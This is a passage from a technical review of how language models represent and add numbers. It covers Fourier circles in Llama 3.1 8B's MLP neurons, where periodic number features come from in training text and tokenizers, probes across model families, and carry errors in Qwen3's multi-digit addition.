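Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's average activation against the sum. The activations rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each neuron's output vector points into the circle of the same period. Neurons with different periods write in directions at right angles to one another, so each group can change its own circle without affecting the others.

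For "four hours after 18:00", the angles should be:

| Number | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 324° | 129.6° | 64.8° |
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 28.8° | 14.4° |
| 22 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° | 158.4° | 79.2° |

Each neuron adds its own output vector, scaled by its activation. The combined vectors of a group point to the sum on a circle, which no single neuron represents alone. For 22, the combined vectors pointed in the right directions on the circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, but had almost no length on the circles of periods 50 and 100.

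The four working circles are not enough to identify 22, because 2 and 42 share its position on all of them. Something other than these neurons must supply the approximate size. The errors in plain addition also suggest this. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, the model made most of its additional mistakes on pairs of large numbers. They suspect that their threshold excluded neurons with long periods.

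The circle of period 2 depends on the two parity neurons whose removal shifts probability to neighbouring answers. One responds to an even plus an odd number, the other only to two even numbers, and they push in opposite directions. The pair only approximates a parity wave, because the "even" neuron does not respond to two odd numbers, whose sum is also even.

### How multiplication could add the angles

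Placing the sum of two numbers on a circle requires multiplying the sine and cosine of one by those of the other, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) stresses in comparing the Clock with the Pizza. A gated neuron can compute such a product directly. The following derivation is idealized, and no one has fitted it to Llama's weights.

Write A = 2πa/T and B = 2πb/T for the angles of the two numbers. If the gate reads cos A, the up vector reads cos B, and SiLU is left out for the moment, the neuron computes

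cos A · cos B = ½·cos(A+B) + ½·cos(A−B).

The first term depends only on the sum. The second is a nuisance, because it differs between 18 + 4 and 11 + 11. To remove it, give each neuron a phase φ, which shifts both of its inputs:

cos(A+φ) · cos(B+φ) = ½·cos(A+B+2φ) + ½·cos(A−B).

The phase φ changes the first term but not the second. Suppose each neuron writes at the angle −2φ on the output circle, and the phases are chosen so that these output directions are evenly spaced. The second term's contributions then cancel, because they are equal in size and point in evenly spaced directions. The first term's contributions add up to a point at angle A+B.

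Three neurons are enough. On the circle of period 10, they give:

| Phase φ | Output direction | Product for 18 + 4 | Product for 11 + 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | −0.25 | 0.65 |
| 60° | 240° | −0.89 | 0.01 |
| 120° | 120° | −0.07 | 0.83 |

The products are completely different for the two sums, but in both cases the three arrows add up to the point (0.23, 0.71). This point lies at 72°, the position of numbers that end in 2.

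SiLU distorts the gate's value, but a second set of neurons can correct this exactly. Shifting a neuron's phase by 180° flips the sign of both its inputs and leaves its output direction unchanged. Because SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x, the outputs of the original and shifted neurons add up to the undistorted product. The two sets together have six neurons per circle. On the circle of period 2, all sines are zero and cos A · cos B already equals cos(A+B), so no terms need to be cancelled.

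Gromov used the same principle with squaring neurons and random phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a similar balance of phases lets two-layer networks find the right sum. It compares this to a majority vote in which the noise of individual neurons cancels out.

### The measured neurons

Some of Llama's neurons resemble the idealized ones. Feucht and colleagues call a neuron "split" if its gate reads mainly one input and its up vector mainly the other. In one neuron of period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up value responds when the offset leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. Their product is therefore largest for certain pairs whose sum also leaves remainder 1. By their criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons are split for questions about hours, and Feucht and colleagues suspect this helps the model use the multiplication.

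The other neurons are mixed, with both the gate and the up vector reading both inputs. If both vectors read the same sum of two waves, cos A + cos B, the neuron squares that sum, as the neurons in Gromov's construction do. Squaring also produces terms in 2A and 2B, which the three-neuron arrangement above would not remove. Gromov's construction needs many neurons to cancel these terms accurately. Llama has only a handful per circle, so it would need well-chosen phases to cancel them.

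For plain addition, all 28 neurons are mixed, so the simple derivation fits calendar questions better, even though it seems designed for addition. The classification is less certain for addition, however, because it depends on the subspaces for a and b, which DAS could not separate well in that task.

Six neurons have period 5, the same number as in the idealized scheme, but this could be a coincidence. There is better evidence that their errors roughly cancel: when the researchers kept the offset fixed and changed the starting hour, the six neurons' combined arrow turned by approximately the right amount for the new sum. A stricter test would hold the sum constant, vary a − b, and measure how far each group's arrow moves.

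### Compared with GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark had narrowed the combining step in GPT-J to a few MLPs but had not found the operation those MLPs perform. In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers can now identify neurons in one layer, the inputs they multiply and the circles they write to. The gate also supports Kantamneni and Tegmark's suspicion that Llama can add in ways GPT-J cannot.

The helix had no circles of period 20 or 50, both of which Llama's addition neurons use. This may help to explain why it fitted Llama's last token less well than GPT-J's. Nobody has yet reported a fit with all six periods. Feucht and colleagues limit their claims to this one model and to questions that count forwards, so they do not establish how it answers questions such as "four months before July".

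They also did not study how Llama gets from 14 to February. The model does not seem to have a general method for taking remainders. It answers every month question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 68% when the sum lies in the second cycle and 31% in the third. It does worse when asked directly for a sum mod 12 than on calendar questions with sums of the same size. Later layers may have learned which month goes with each of the smaller numbers.

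## Where the periodic features come from: models trained under controlled conditions

Llama's addition neurons write to circles whose periods all divide 100. Nobody chose those periods, and predicting the next word doesn't obviously require them. To find out where they come from, Fu and colleagues trained their own models, most with about 300 million parameters, and changed one factor at a time. Comparing existing models couldn't answer the question, because any two usually differ in training text, architecture and tokenizer at once.

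The embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 can have a Fourier spike at period T. They can also be separable, which means that a linear probe can read n mod T from the embedding of n. Almost everything examined has the spikes, but separability depends on the training text, the architecture and the tokenizer.

### Round numbers and periodic counts

Every pretrained model in the study has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The models include transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the word-embedding models GloVe and FastText. Raw counts of the numbers in the training text have the same spikes.

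The likely reason is that people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed more than 1.7 million occurrences of numbers in the British National Corpus. Small numbers appear more often than large ones, but round numbers appear more often than others of similar size. People round 99 up to 100 or write "nearly 100", and manufacturers sell goods in packs of ten. Counts therefore rise at 10, 20 and 30 and fall in between, which produces spikes at period 10 and its harmonics.

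A network could learn this pattern without learning anything about residues. Fu and colleagues' models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. If 40 is more common than 41, it should get a higher logit in most contexts, and a model can do this by giving the vectors of all common numbers a component in a shared direction. The rise and fall of the counts would then appear in the embeddings.

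### Why a spike is not enough

The theorem that separates the two properties concerns the total power at period T and its harmonics,

Φ(T) = Σ ‖F(ℓN/T)‖², summed over ℓ = 1, …, T−1,

where F is the Fourier transform of the N number vectors and T divides N. Sort the numbers into T groups by residue and average the vectors in each group. Fu and colleagues prove that Φ(T)/N is the variance of these T averages around the overall average.

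Power at period T is therefore necessary. If Φ(T) is zero, all groups have the same average, and a logistic regression probe like theirs does no better than chance. But power is not sufficient, because for any C and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ(T) above C for which no linear classifier exceeds an accuracy of 1/T + ε.

The proof uses the line introduced earlier, on which the number n = r + mT lies at

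e(n) = A·r + B·m,

with r as the residue and m as the block. Take T = 10, A = 5 and the numbers 0 to 999, with two values of B:

| Number | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.03 | e(n) with B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 108 | 8 | 10 | 40.3 | 350 |
| 109 | 9 | 10 | 45.3 | 355 |
| 997 | 7 | 99 | 37.97 | 3,104 |
| 998 | 8 | 99 | 42.97 | 3,109 |

With B = 0.03, all numbers ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43 on the line, and no other numbers do. With B = 31, they are scattered from 40 to 3,109 among numbers with every other ending. A linear classifier gives each of the ten residues a score that changes at a constant rate along the line. The residue with the highest score can change at most nine times, so the classifier can only divide the line into at most ten intervals and assign one residue to each. Raising B from 0.03 to 31 therefore lowers its best accuracy from 100% to about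 10.9%.

Φ(10) is 206,250 in both cases. The group averages are 5 apart for any value of B, because B·m has the same average in every group. The two terms also have to share a direction, because if r and m had separate directions, a probe could recover r perfectly regardless of m.

Increasing B adds power at all the other periods. With B = 0.03, the power at period 10 is millions of times that at neighbouring periods, but with B = 31 it is only about 2.6 times as high. With B = 50, the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n, a straight line with no peak at period 10. So the theorem limits what one can infer from the amount of power, but its construction doesn't produce a tall, isolated spike that is useless to a probe.

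Such spikes can still occur, because a spectrum pools many numbers while a probe has to classify each one separately. The numbers from 0 to 999 form ten groups of 100 that share a last digit. Suppose their vectors lie on a line, the ten group averages have a variance of 0.1, and the vectors in each group scatter randomly around their average with a variance of 1. The harmonics of period 10 then have on average about twelve times the power of other waves, but the groups overlap so much that a probe does little better than guessing.

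Fu and colleagues compared their transformer with an LSTM trained on the same text. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM has more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but probes recover a number's remainder from it no better than chance for every modulus they tried. Along the best single direction, the separation between groups of numbers with different remainders, relative to the scatter within each group, is about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer.

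The scatter in the LSTM's embeddings also has a variance about 8,600 times as large in some directions as in others. If the periodic signal lies in the noisy directions, the scatter hides it. The spectrum can't show this because it sums the power over all directions.

### What the text has to contain

To find out which part of the training text makes residues separable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages under different restrictions. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100:

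κ = 100 · (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

With the original text, κ at T = 10 is 85.4, so the probe correctly predicts the last digit of about 87% of the numbers it was not trained on. The table lists the restrictions and their scores.

| Training condition | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text, context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
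| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | Chance |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained under every restriction, including the last, in which the researchers replaced each number in the text with one drawn at random according to the overall counts. A model trained on this text can learn how common each number is but nothing about where it belongs, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce the spikes.

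Separability requires information about which tokens appear together, and the model gets it from both the words around a number and the other numbers in the text. In the swapped condition, the researchers gave each text a run of numbers from other documents. Neighbouring numbers still fitted each other but no longer fitted the words, and κ fell to 28.8. In the segment conditions, the researchers left the text unchanged but blocked attention between segments. With one number per segment, the model could relate a number to the words around it but not to other numbers, and κ was 45.0. Each source helps by itself, but the model needs both to reach a κ of 85.4.

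How much each contributes is less clear, because cutting the text into segments also removes distant words, and shortening the context also removes other numbers. The experiments also don't identify which words or phrases carry the information.

Scores also vary with the modulus. On the original text, κ is 96.1 for T = 2, 63.5 for T = 5 and 34.9 for T = 4, and it is near zero for T = 3, 7 and 9. The probe does worse at T = 5 than at T = 10, even though the last digit determines the residue mod 5, because a linear probe can't simply merge two of its classes. For example, numbers ending in 3 and 8 both have residue 3 mod 5, but they lie on opposite sides of a circle of period 10.

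Separability might also help a model learn arithmetic faster. Fu and colleagues trained two of the models further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained with random numbers. This is weak evidence that residues in particular help, because using random numbers also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, including their size.

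### How co-occurrence can produce waves

Karkada and colleagues offer a theory of how such statistics turn into geometry. They start from how often two words i and j appear near each other, P(i,j), compared with what their separate frequencies P(i) and P(j) would produce by chance:

M(i,j) ≈ log[ P(i,j) / (P(i)·P(j)) ].

Word-embedding methods learn vectors whose dot products approximate M. Suppose that for the twelve months M depends only on the time between them, so that M(i,j) = C(i−j). Each row of the table M is then the row above it, shifted by one month. If one multiplies such a table by a wave that completes k cycles per year, the result is the same wave, multiplied by a constant:

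Σ C(i−j)·cos(2πkj/12) = λ(k)·cos(2πki/12), summed over the twelve months j.

The waves are therefore the eigenvectors of C, and λ(k) is the strength of the k-th wave. The embedding of month i consists of cos(2πki/12) and sin(2πki/12), each with an amplitude proportional to the square root of λ(k). In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months, so the wave with one cycle per year is the strongest. Its sine and cosine place the months on a circle.

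The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues reset all co-occurrences between months to the level expected by chance, so the circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Each month's place in the year also affects how often it appears with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. Something similar may happen in the transformer that was never given two numbers together but still reached a κ of 45.0.

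Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords and of directions in the night sky, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They also checked the months on a smaller collection of Wikipedia text, where a rule that depends only on the distance between two months explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The mathematics is the same as in networks trained on modular addition, but here the symmetry is in the text, and the model has no operation to learn.

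The theory does not yet explain the periods 2, 5 and 10. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of a sequence with open ends, but they tested historical years and US states. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially along such a sequence, the height of a short wave is roughly proportional to its period. Period 10 would then be almost exactly as strong as periods 9.9 and 10.1, so there would be slow waves but no spike at period 10.

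A spike would appear only if co-occurrence repeated every ten numbers. Round numbers could cause this if 20 appears with 30 more often than with 27. But this would violate the theory's assumption that numbers are interchangeable, because 23 and 33 need not appear together as often as 20 and 30 do.

The tokenizer can add another kind of repetition. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Karkada and colleagues examined, splits numbers into digits. It has similar vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935, which end in the same tokens.

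### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues kept the training text fixed and compared architectures and two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. An optimizer is a rule for updating a network's weights during training. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks, like the LSTM, but newer.

| κ at T = 10 | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
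| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | Near 0 |

Neither optimizer is better for all three newer architectures, and both produce almost the same spectra. Two older methods trained on the same text fall in between, with κ values of 29.3 for word2vec and 27.1 for PPMI, which is based directly on co-occurrence counts.

The LSTM did better with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. They raised κ to 39 at T = 10 and 85 at T = 2 and made the scatter within residue groups much more even. Reading text one token at a time can't explain the original LSTM's poor results, since the other two recurrent networks do well. Its depth doesn't explain them either, because a version with 4 layers instead of 12 also failed.

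It is still unclear why residual connections have this effect. The probes read only the embeddings, so an LSTM without residual connections might compute residues in a later layer. In GPT-J, the fitted helix worked much better after the first layer than in the embeddings.

In the transformer, spikes and separability grew together and smoothly during training, with no sudden jump like the one in grokking.

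### Learning the features from addition alone

A model can also learn separable residues without being trained on text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights, using only addition problems. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. In the other, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each fit in one token.

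Take 123,456 + 654,789 = 778,245. For the last token of the answer, the model has to add 456 and 789, which gives 1,245, and output 245. In general, each output token satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the tokens in the same position and the carry is 0 or 1. This is modular addition, the task in which small transformers develop circles. Since 1000 = 2³ · 5³, residues mod 2, 5 and 10 are all consistent with the wrap-around at 1000. With both optimizers, the embeddings developed sharp spikes at these periods and nearly perfect separability.

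The researchers also trained a probe that projects each embedding onto a circle and reads the last digit from its angle. The probe was right for 84% of the test numbers when the model had been trained on nine-digit sums, but for only 11% when the model had been trained on three-digit sums.

Three-digit sums that stay below 1,000 never wrap around. The equation 123 + 456 = 579 is equally true mod 1000 and mod 1111, so the task favours no particular period. Probes stayed near chance for every modulus, and the spectrum depended on the optimizer and the random starting weights. With AdamW, one network grokked the task, while another never learned to solve new sums. These results fit those for GPT-2-XL, which also developed no short waves when trained from scratch on single-token sums.

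Besides wrap-around, the two versions differ in how often sums repeat. There are only about 500,000 three-digit sums of this kind, and the models saw each one roughly 1,000 times, whereas nine-digit sums hardly ever repeat. To separate the effects of repetition and wrap-around, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. Splitting numbers into groups of three digits produced the spikes and separable residues, while a tokenizer that represents most six-digit numbers as single tokens produced neither. This supports the wrap-around explanation, although the second tokenizer also needs a far larger vocabulary, so the model sees each number token much less often.

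Changing the number base tests whether the periods come from decimal notation. The researchers wrote six-digit sums in three bases:

| Base | Moduli with near-perfect probes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5, 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5, 15 |
| 16 | None |

In base 15, period 3 replaces period 2, so the notation determines the periods. Fu and colleagues explain the failure in base 16 with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition mod 10 splits into additions mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 splits into additions mod 3 and mod 5. But 16 has no factors that allow such a split, so learning residues for smaller moduli helps the model less.

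This can't be the whole explanation, because small transformers learn circles for addition mod 113, which is prime and so can't be split either. Those circles have arbitrary frequencies, as do the spikes in the base-16 model. That model may therefore also use circles for addition, with frequencies that don't match the moduli the probes test.

### What this means for earlier evidence

On their project page, Fu and colleagues call Fourier spikes "a weak diagnostic". Their paper cites Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition and Zhou and colleagues' work on GPT-2-XL as examples of studies that infer modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies to some of the evidence in these studies but not to their main causal results.

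Zhou and colleagues found spikes in the embeddings of many pretrained models and took them as a sign that pretraining supplies useful periodic features. The spikes could instead have come from the counts, which weakens the argument from embeddings most.

For GPT-2, however, the conclusion is right about residues. Fu and colleagues ran their probe on eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters and found κ of at least 98 for T = 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The frozen embeddings that helped GPT-2-small learn exact addition therefore contained readable last digits, but this doesn't prove that the digits are why the embeddings helped.

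Some of the larger models also separate residues for moduli unrelated to decimal notation. At T = 3, κ is below zero for GPT-2-XL but 99.8 for Llama 3 8B, and DeepSeek-V3 reaches 84.4 at T = 7. Round numbers and three-digit tokens would not favour these moduli, so text probably contains other regularities that nobody has identified yet.

The spectra of layer outputs in GPT-J and Phi-2 are also weaker evidence than they seemed. A model biased toward round numbers would give higher logits to 90, 100 and 110 whatever the sum is, which would also produce a spike at period 10. A wave in a layer's output is evidence that the layer helps with addition only if the wave's peak moves with the answer.

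In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the wave of period 2 alone kept almost all answers correctly odd or even. The filtering experiments and Nanda and colleagues' ablations remain valid because both measure how removing the waves changes the output.

Kantamneni and Tegmark had already called their Fourier analysis preliminary, and their case for the helix, including its period-2 circle, rests mainly on patching. The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B depends even less on Fourier spectra. Neither the swaps between prompts nor the removal of the 28 neurons used a spectrum, although Feucht and colleagues did use probes to choose the periods for steering.

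Such probes can also find circles that a model doesn't seem to use. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives an example from counting in several open models, including two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma 4. At the last point examined in each network, a probe could read the count's position on a circle of period 10. The researchers then rotated that position by the angle for one to nine more items. At most 6 of 180 answers per model changed, none to the number matching the new angle. Rotating a random pair of directions had just as much effect.

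## Other model families, ordinary text and long numbers

Most of the causal evidence so far comes from short sums in bare prompts, in models that represent each number as one token. The numbers that language models process more often appear in recipes, dates and medical codes, and many span several tokens. Some widely used model families split every number into digits, so they have no single token embedding for a number such as 93.

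### Reading numbers from embeddings

The Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families have one token for each number from 0 to 999. A researcher therefore has exactly one embedding per number, which makes it hard to test a probe fairly. An ordinary classifier can't recognise a number that was missing from its training data, because it has learned nothing about that class. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, avoided this problem by describing every number in advance as a list of waves. Their probe scores all 1,000 numbers for an embedding x at once:

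scores(x) = (W_out · S)ᵀ · (W_in · x).

S is a fixed table of each number's sines and cosines at many frequencies. W_in compresses the embedding to 100 values, and W_out maps the sines and cosines to 100 values as well. Training adjusts only these two matrices, which all numbers share, so the probe can also score numbers that were not in its training data.

The probe decoded such numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the models, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits did worse. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, accuracy fell to zero.

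OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings have no regular waves and the probe did poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore doesn't require regular waves in the embeddings, although later layers might still create such waves.

Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether models make more mistakes with numbers that the probe misreads. In the Llama 3 model with a billion parameters, the misread numbers were 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 could occur as an input in the addition test, where it appears in about 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the errors. Three of the numbers could occur in the subtraction test, where they appear in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors, so they were not linked to more mistakes there.

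The researchers got better evidence by adjusting the four embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This suggests that an irregular embedding can cause mistakes, but the test covered only four numbers in one model.

### Shared frequencies

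In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of number embeddings, then measured how well these similarities agreed between models. For every pair of models, the similarities agreed better for numbers than for randomly chosen tokens.

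The models also share their strongest frequencies. When the researchers ranked the waves in each model's number embeddings by strength, all eight models had the same top 63. The exact figure means little, because the researchers chose the longest list on which all the models agreed perfectly. Random tokens showed no comparable agreement, however.

The paper describes these representations as almost perfectly universal. That description fits the embeddings better than addition as a whole, since two models can share frequencies but use them differently. The similarity between models may also come partly from similar training text, because Fu and colleagues found the same decimal periods in raw counts of numbers.

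### Numbers in ordinary text

To study numbers in context, Štefánik and colleagues collected about 700,000 passages, including recipes, legal dates, medical codes and mathematics problems. They also built a stricter probe. Kadlčík's probe can mix many waves into each of its 100 values, whereas the new one allows each value a single wave with a learned amplitude A, phase φ and frequency f:

score(n) = Σ Aᵢ · sin(φᵢ + fᵢ·n) · (W_in · x)ᵢ, summed over the probe's values i.

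They trained both probes separately on every layer of six models and tested them on unseen numbers. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases. Nearly all the results below 80% came from the first and last layers, where the information is spread over many more waves. In the middle layers, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others too, mainly because the residual stream carries a vector forward largely intact.

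In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on arithmetic prompts worked on other arithmetic prompts but failed on ordinary text, while a probe trained on ordinary text worked on both. The model therefore seems to use the same code for numbers in both settings, and the first probe probably relied partly on features that happened to accompany numbers in its narrow set of prompts. Probes fitted to prompts such as "15+93=" could have the same weakness.

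These results show that the waves are present in ordinary text, but they don't show that a model calculates with them there. Claude's use of its 6 + 9 lookup in a journal citation is better evidence of calculation outside arithmetic prompts, but Anthropic's researchers did not describe that lookup in terms of waves.

Numbers above 999 take several tokens in these models. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that models add less accurately when the numbers span more than one token. To test how much of a long number is encoded in its last token's vector, Štefánik and colleagues inserted numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news articles. Their probe recovered the preceding token from that vector with 99% accuracy in Llama 1B. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for a token five positions back.

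By contrast, the Tuned Lens, a general-purpose tool that is a trained version of the logit lens, recovered number pieces no more than two tokens back, and then only about half the time. A researcher using only this tool would have concluded that the model loses most of the number. Even the better probe sets only a lower limit on what the model can use, because the model can also attend to the earlier tokens.

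### Do clearer waves prevent errors?

Štefánik and colleagues next trained probes to decode the result of a calculation rather than an input. The probes identified products with more than 80% accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes decoded the right result more often when the model went on to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that the clarity of the waves may determine whether the answer is right.

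They tested this by steering. For each number y, they constructed a vector e that the probe read as y. When a model gave a wrong answer, they mixed the vector for the right answer into its internal vector h:

h′ = α·h + (1 − α)·e.

With the best choice of layer and α, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors in three models.

The researchers had to know the right answer to choose e, so the intervention gave the model the answer as well as cleaner waves. It shows that later layers can read an answer in this form, but not that blurred waves caused the original mistake. A fairer test would sharpen whatever waves the model had already produced. Repairing the four embeddings comes closer to this, because it clarified the inputs without supplying the answer.

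Another experiment removed single layers from Llama 3.2 3B instead of writing in the answer. Each was a layer where the probe could no longer detect a correct result that it had detected one layer earlier. The removal improved accuracy in four of six attempts. In the best case for multiplication, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 92.9%. This suggests that some errors arise after the model has computed the right product, though the researchers chose the layers by comparing the probe's readings with the correct answers.

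### When every digit is a token

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models give each digit its own token, while Llama 3 and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 100 takes three tokens in both Qwen and Gemma. Kreitner and colleagues find that even frontier models need long chains of reasoning for basic calculations, and attribute this partly to tokenizers that split numbers.

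When a model splits numbers into digits, its embeddings can't contain a circle of period 100, because there are only ten digits to place on it. The model therefore has to combine several positions to represent larger values. It also writes the answer from left to right, although carries move from right to left. To begin the answer to 123 + 392 + 136 with a 6, it must already account for carries from the units and tens.

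In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 4 12B produces two-digit answers. Using distributed alignment search, they found a 22-dimensional subspace at the last position before the answer. When they replaced its contents with those from another prompt, the model gave that prompt's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the task.

They then divided the subspace into nine directions that help select the next digit and 13 that the output matrix does not use to distinguish between digits. In one test, they combined the values along the nine directions from a prompt with the answer 52 with the values along the 13 from a prompt with the answer 57. Across many such pairs, Gemma wrote the shared first digit and then the second digit of the answer from the prompt that supplied the 13 directions in 77.6% of cases. Gemma evidently computes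 both digits before it writes the first. The researchers found the same division between directions in Ministral 3 14B.

The Fourier evidence is weaker for Gemma than for Llama. The last digit of the sum forms a circle in Gemma from about layer 35. But when Juan and colleagues swapped only the 11 directions most aligned with Fourier features, they recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma and 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison favours Llama somewhat, because 11 directions are half of Gemma's subspace but more than two thirds of Llama's 16-direction subspace. Steering the Fourier features directly made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is near chance.

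Gemma thus has circles that seem to have little effect on its answers. Its tokenizer may not be the cause, since the two models also differ in training, size and architecture.

The same experiments included sums given to Gemma as images. A subspace learned from text recovered only part of the effect on images, and one learned from images recovered only part of the effect on text, with an average of 53% for the same operation. The average rose to 91% after the researchers rotated and rescaled the subspace. The model arranges numbers similarly for text and images, but along different directions.

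*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that tracks only the tens digit of the sum. So a model can have components for separate digits even when it reads a multi-digit number as a single token.

### Carrying across ten columns

Long addition makes carries much more important. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and write only the answer. At each column, the correct digit is

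digit = (column sum + carry) mod 10.

The column sum depends on three digits, but the carry can depend on every column to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down. For column p, numbered from the left, it is

Φ(p) = r(p+1)/10 + r(p+2)/100 + r(p+3)/1000 + …,

where r(p+1) is the sum of the digits one column to the right, and so on.

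In 123 + 392 + 136, the column sums are 5, 14 and 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. This rounds down to a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6 and the full answer is 651. Adding the last two digits of each number, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100 gives the same carry potential.

If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly off, the carry changes only when Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues assume that the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With δ for the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is then

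P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The two terms stand for a carry that is too low and one that is too high. Fitting this curve to Qwen3-4B's errors gave σ ≈ 0.05, which implies the following error rates:

| Carry potential | Correct carry | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | Almost 0% |
| 1.90 | 1 | 2% |
| 1.96 | 1 | 21% |
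| 1.99 | 1 | 42% |

The observed errors followed this pattern, with sharp peaks near whole numbers and few errors in between. The curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. At the fifth digit, which the researchers studied most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. The estimated noise in Qwen3-4B grew from 0.05 with three numbers to add to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five.

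The formula predicts where errors occur better than how many there are. For random digits and σ = 0.05, it predicts that about 4% of digits in the middle columns are wrong. In a separate test over all columns, Qwen3-4B got 13.7% wrong. The first and last columns follow a different pattern, which may account for some of the gap.

Wen and colleagues also examined the vectors in the final layer. These form one cluster per output digit and separate by carry within each cluster. Vectors with the same column sum form a path from one digit's cluster to the next as the carry potential rises, and most wrong answers lie in the gaps between clusters. In four examples, they pushed the vector along such a path. A small push changed the answer when the vector was near a boundary, but a larger one was needed when it was deep inside a cluster. This is causal evidence for the path, although the final layer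 is too close to the output to show much about how the model computed the carry.

### Correcting a wrong carry

The correction method uses one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to estimate the carry potential. If the model's digit doesn't match the column sum plus any plausible carry, the method replaces that digit. A carry is plausible if changing the estimated potential by at most 0.1 could produce it.

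Suppose the probes read a column sum of 5 and a potential of 1.51, but the model writes 7. Potentials from 1.41 to 1.61 all give a carry of 1, so the method changes the 7 to 6. If the estimated potential were 1.96, a carry of 2 would also be plausible, and the 7 would stay.

In Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. The practical gain from the theory is small, because simply replacing each digit with the prediction of a probe trained on the correct digits worked almost as well in this model and better in Qwen3-8B.

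Combining the true carry with a probe's estimate of the column sum gave the correct digit 96.0% of the time, compared with only 90.5% for the true column sum and a probe's estimate of the carry. The model's vectors therefore contain the column sum more reliably than the carry, which supports the idea that carries cause most of the errors.

### Off by one and off by ten

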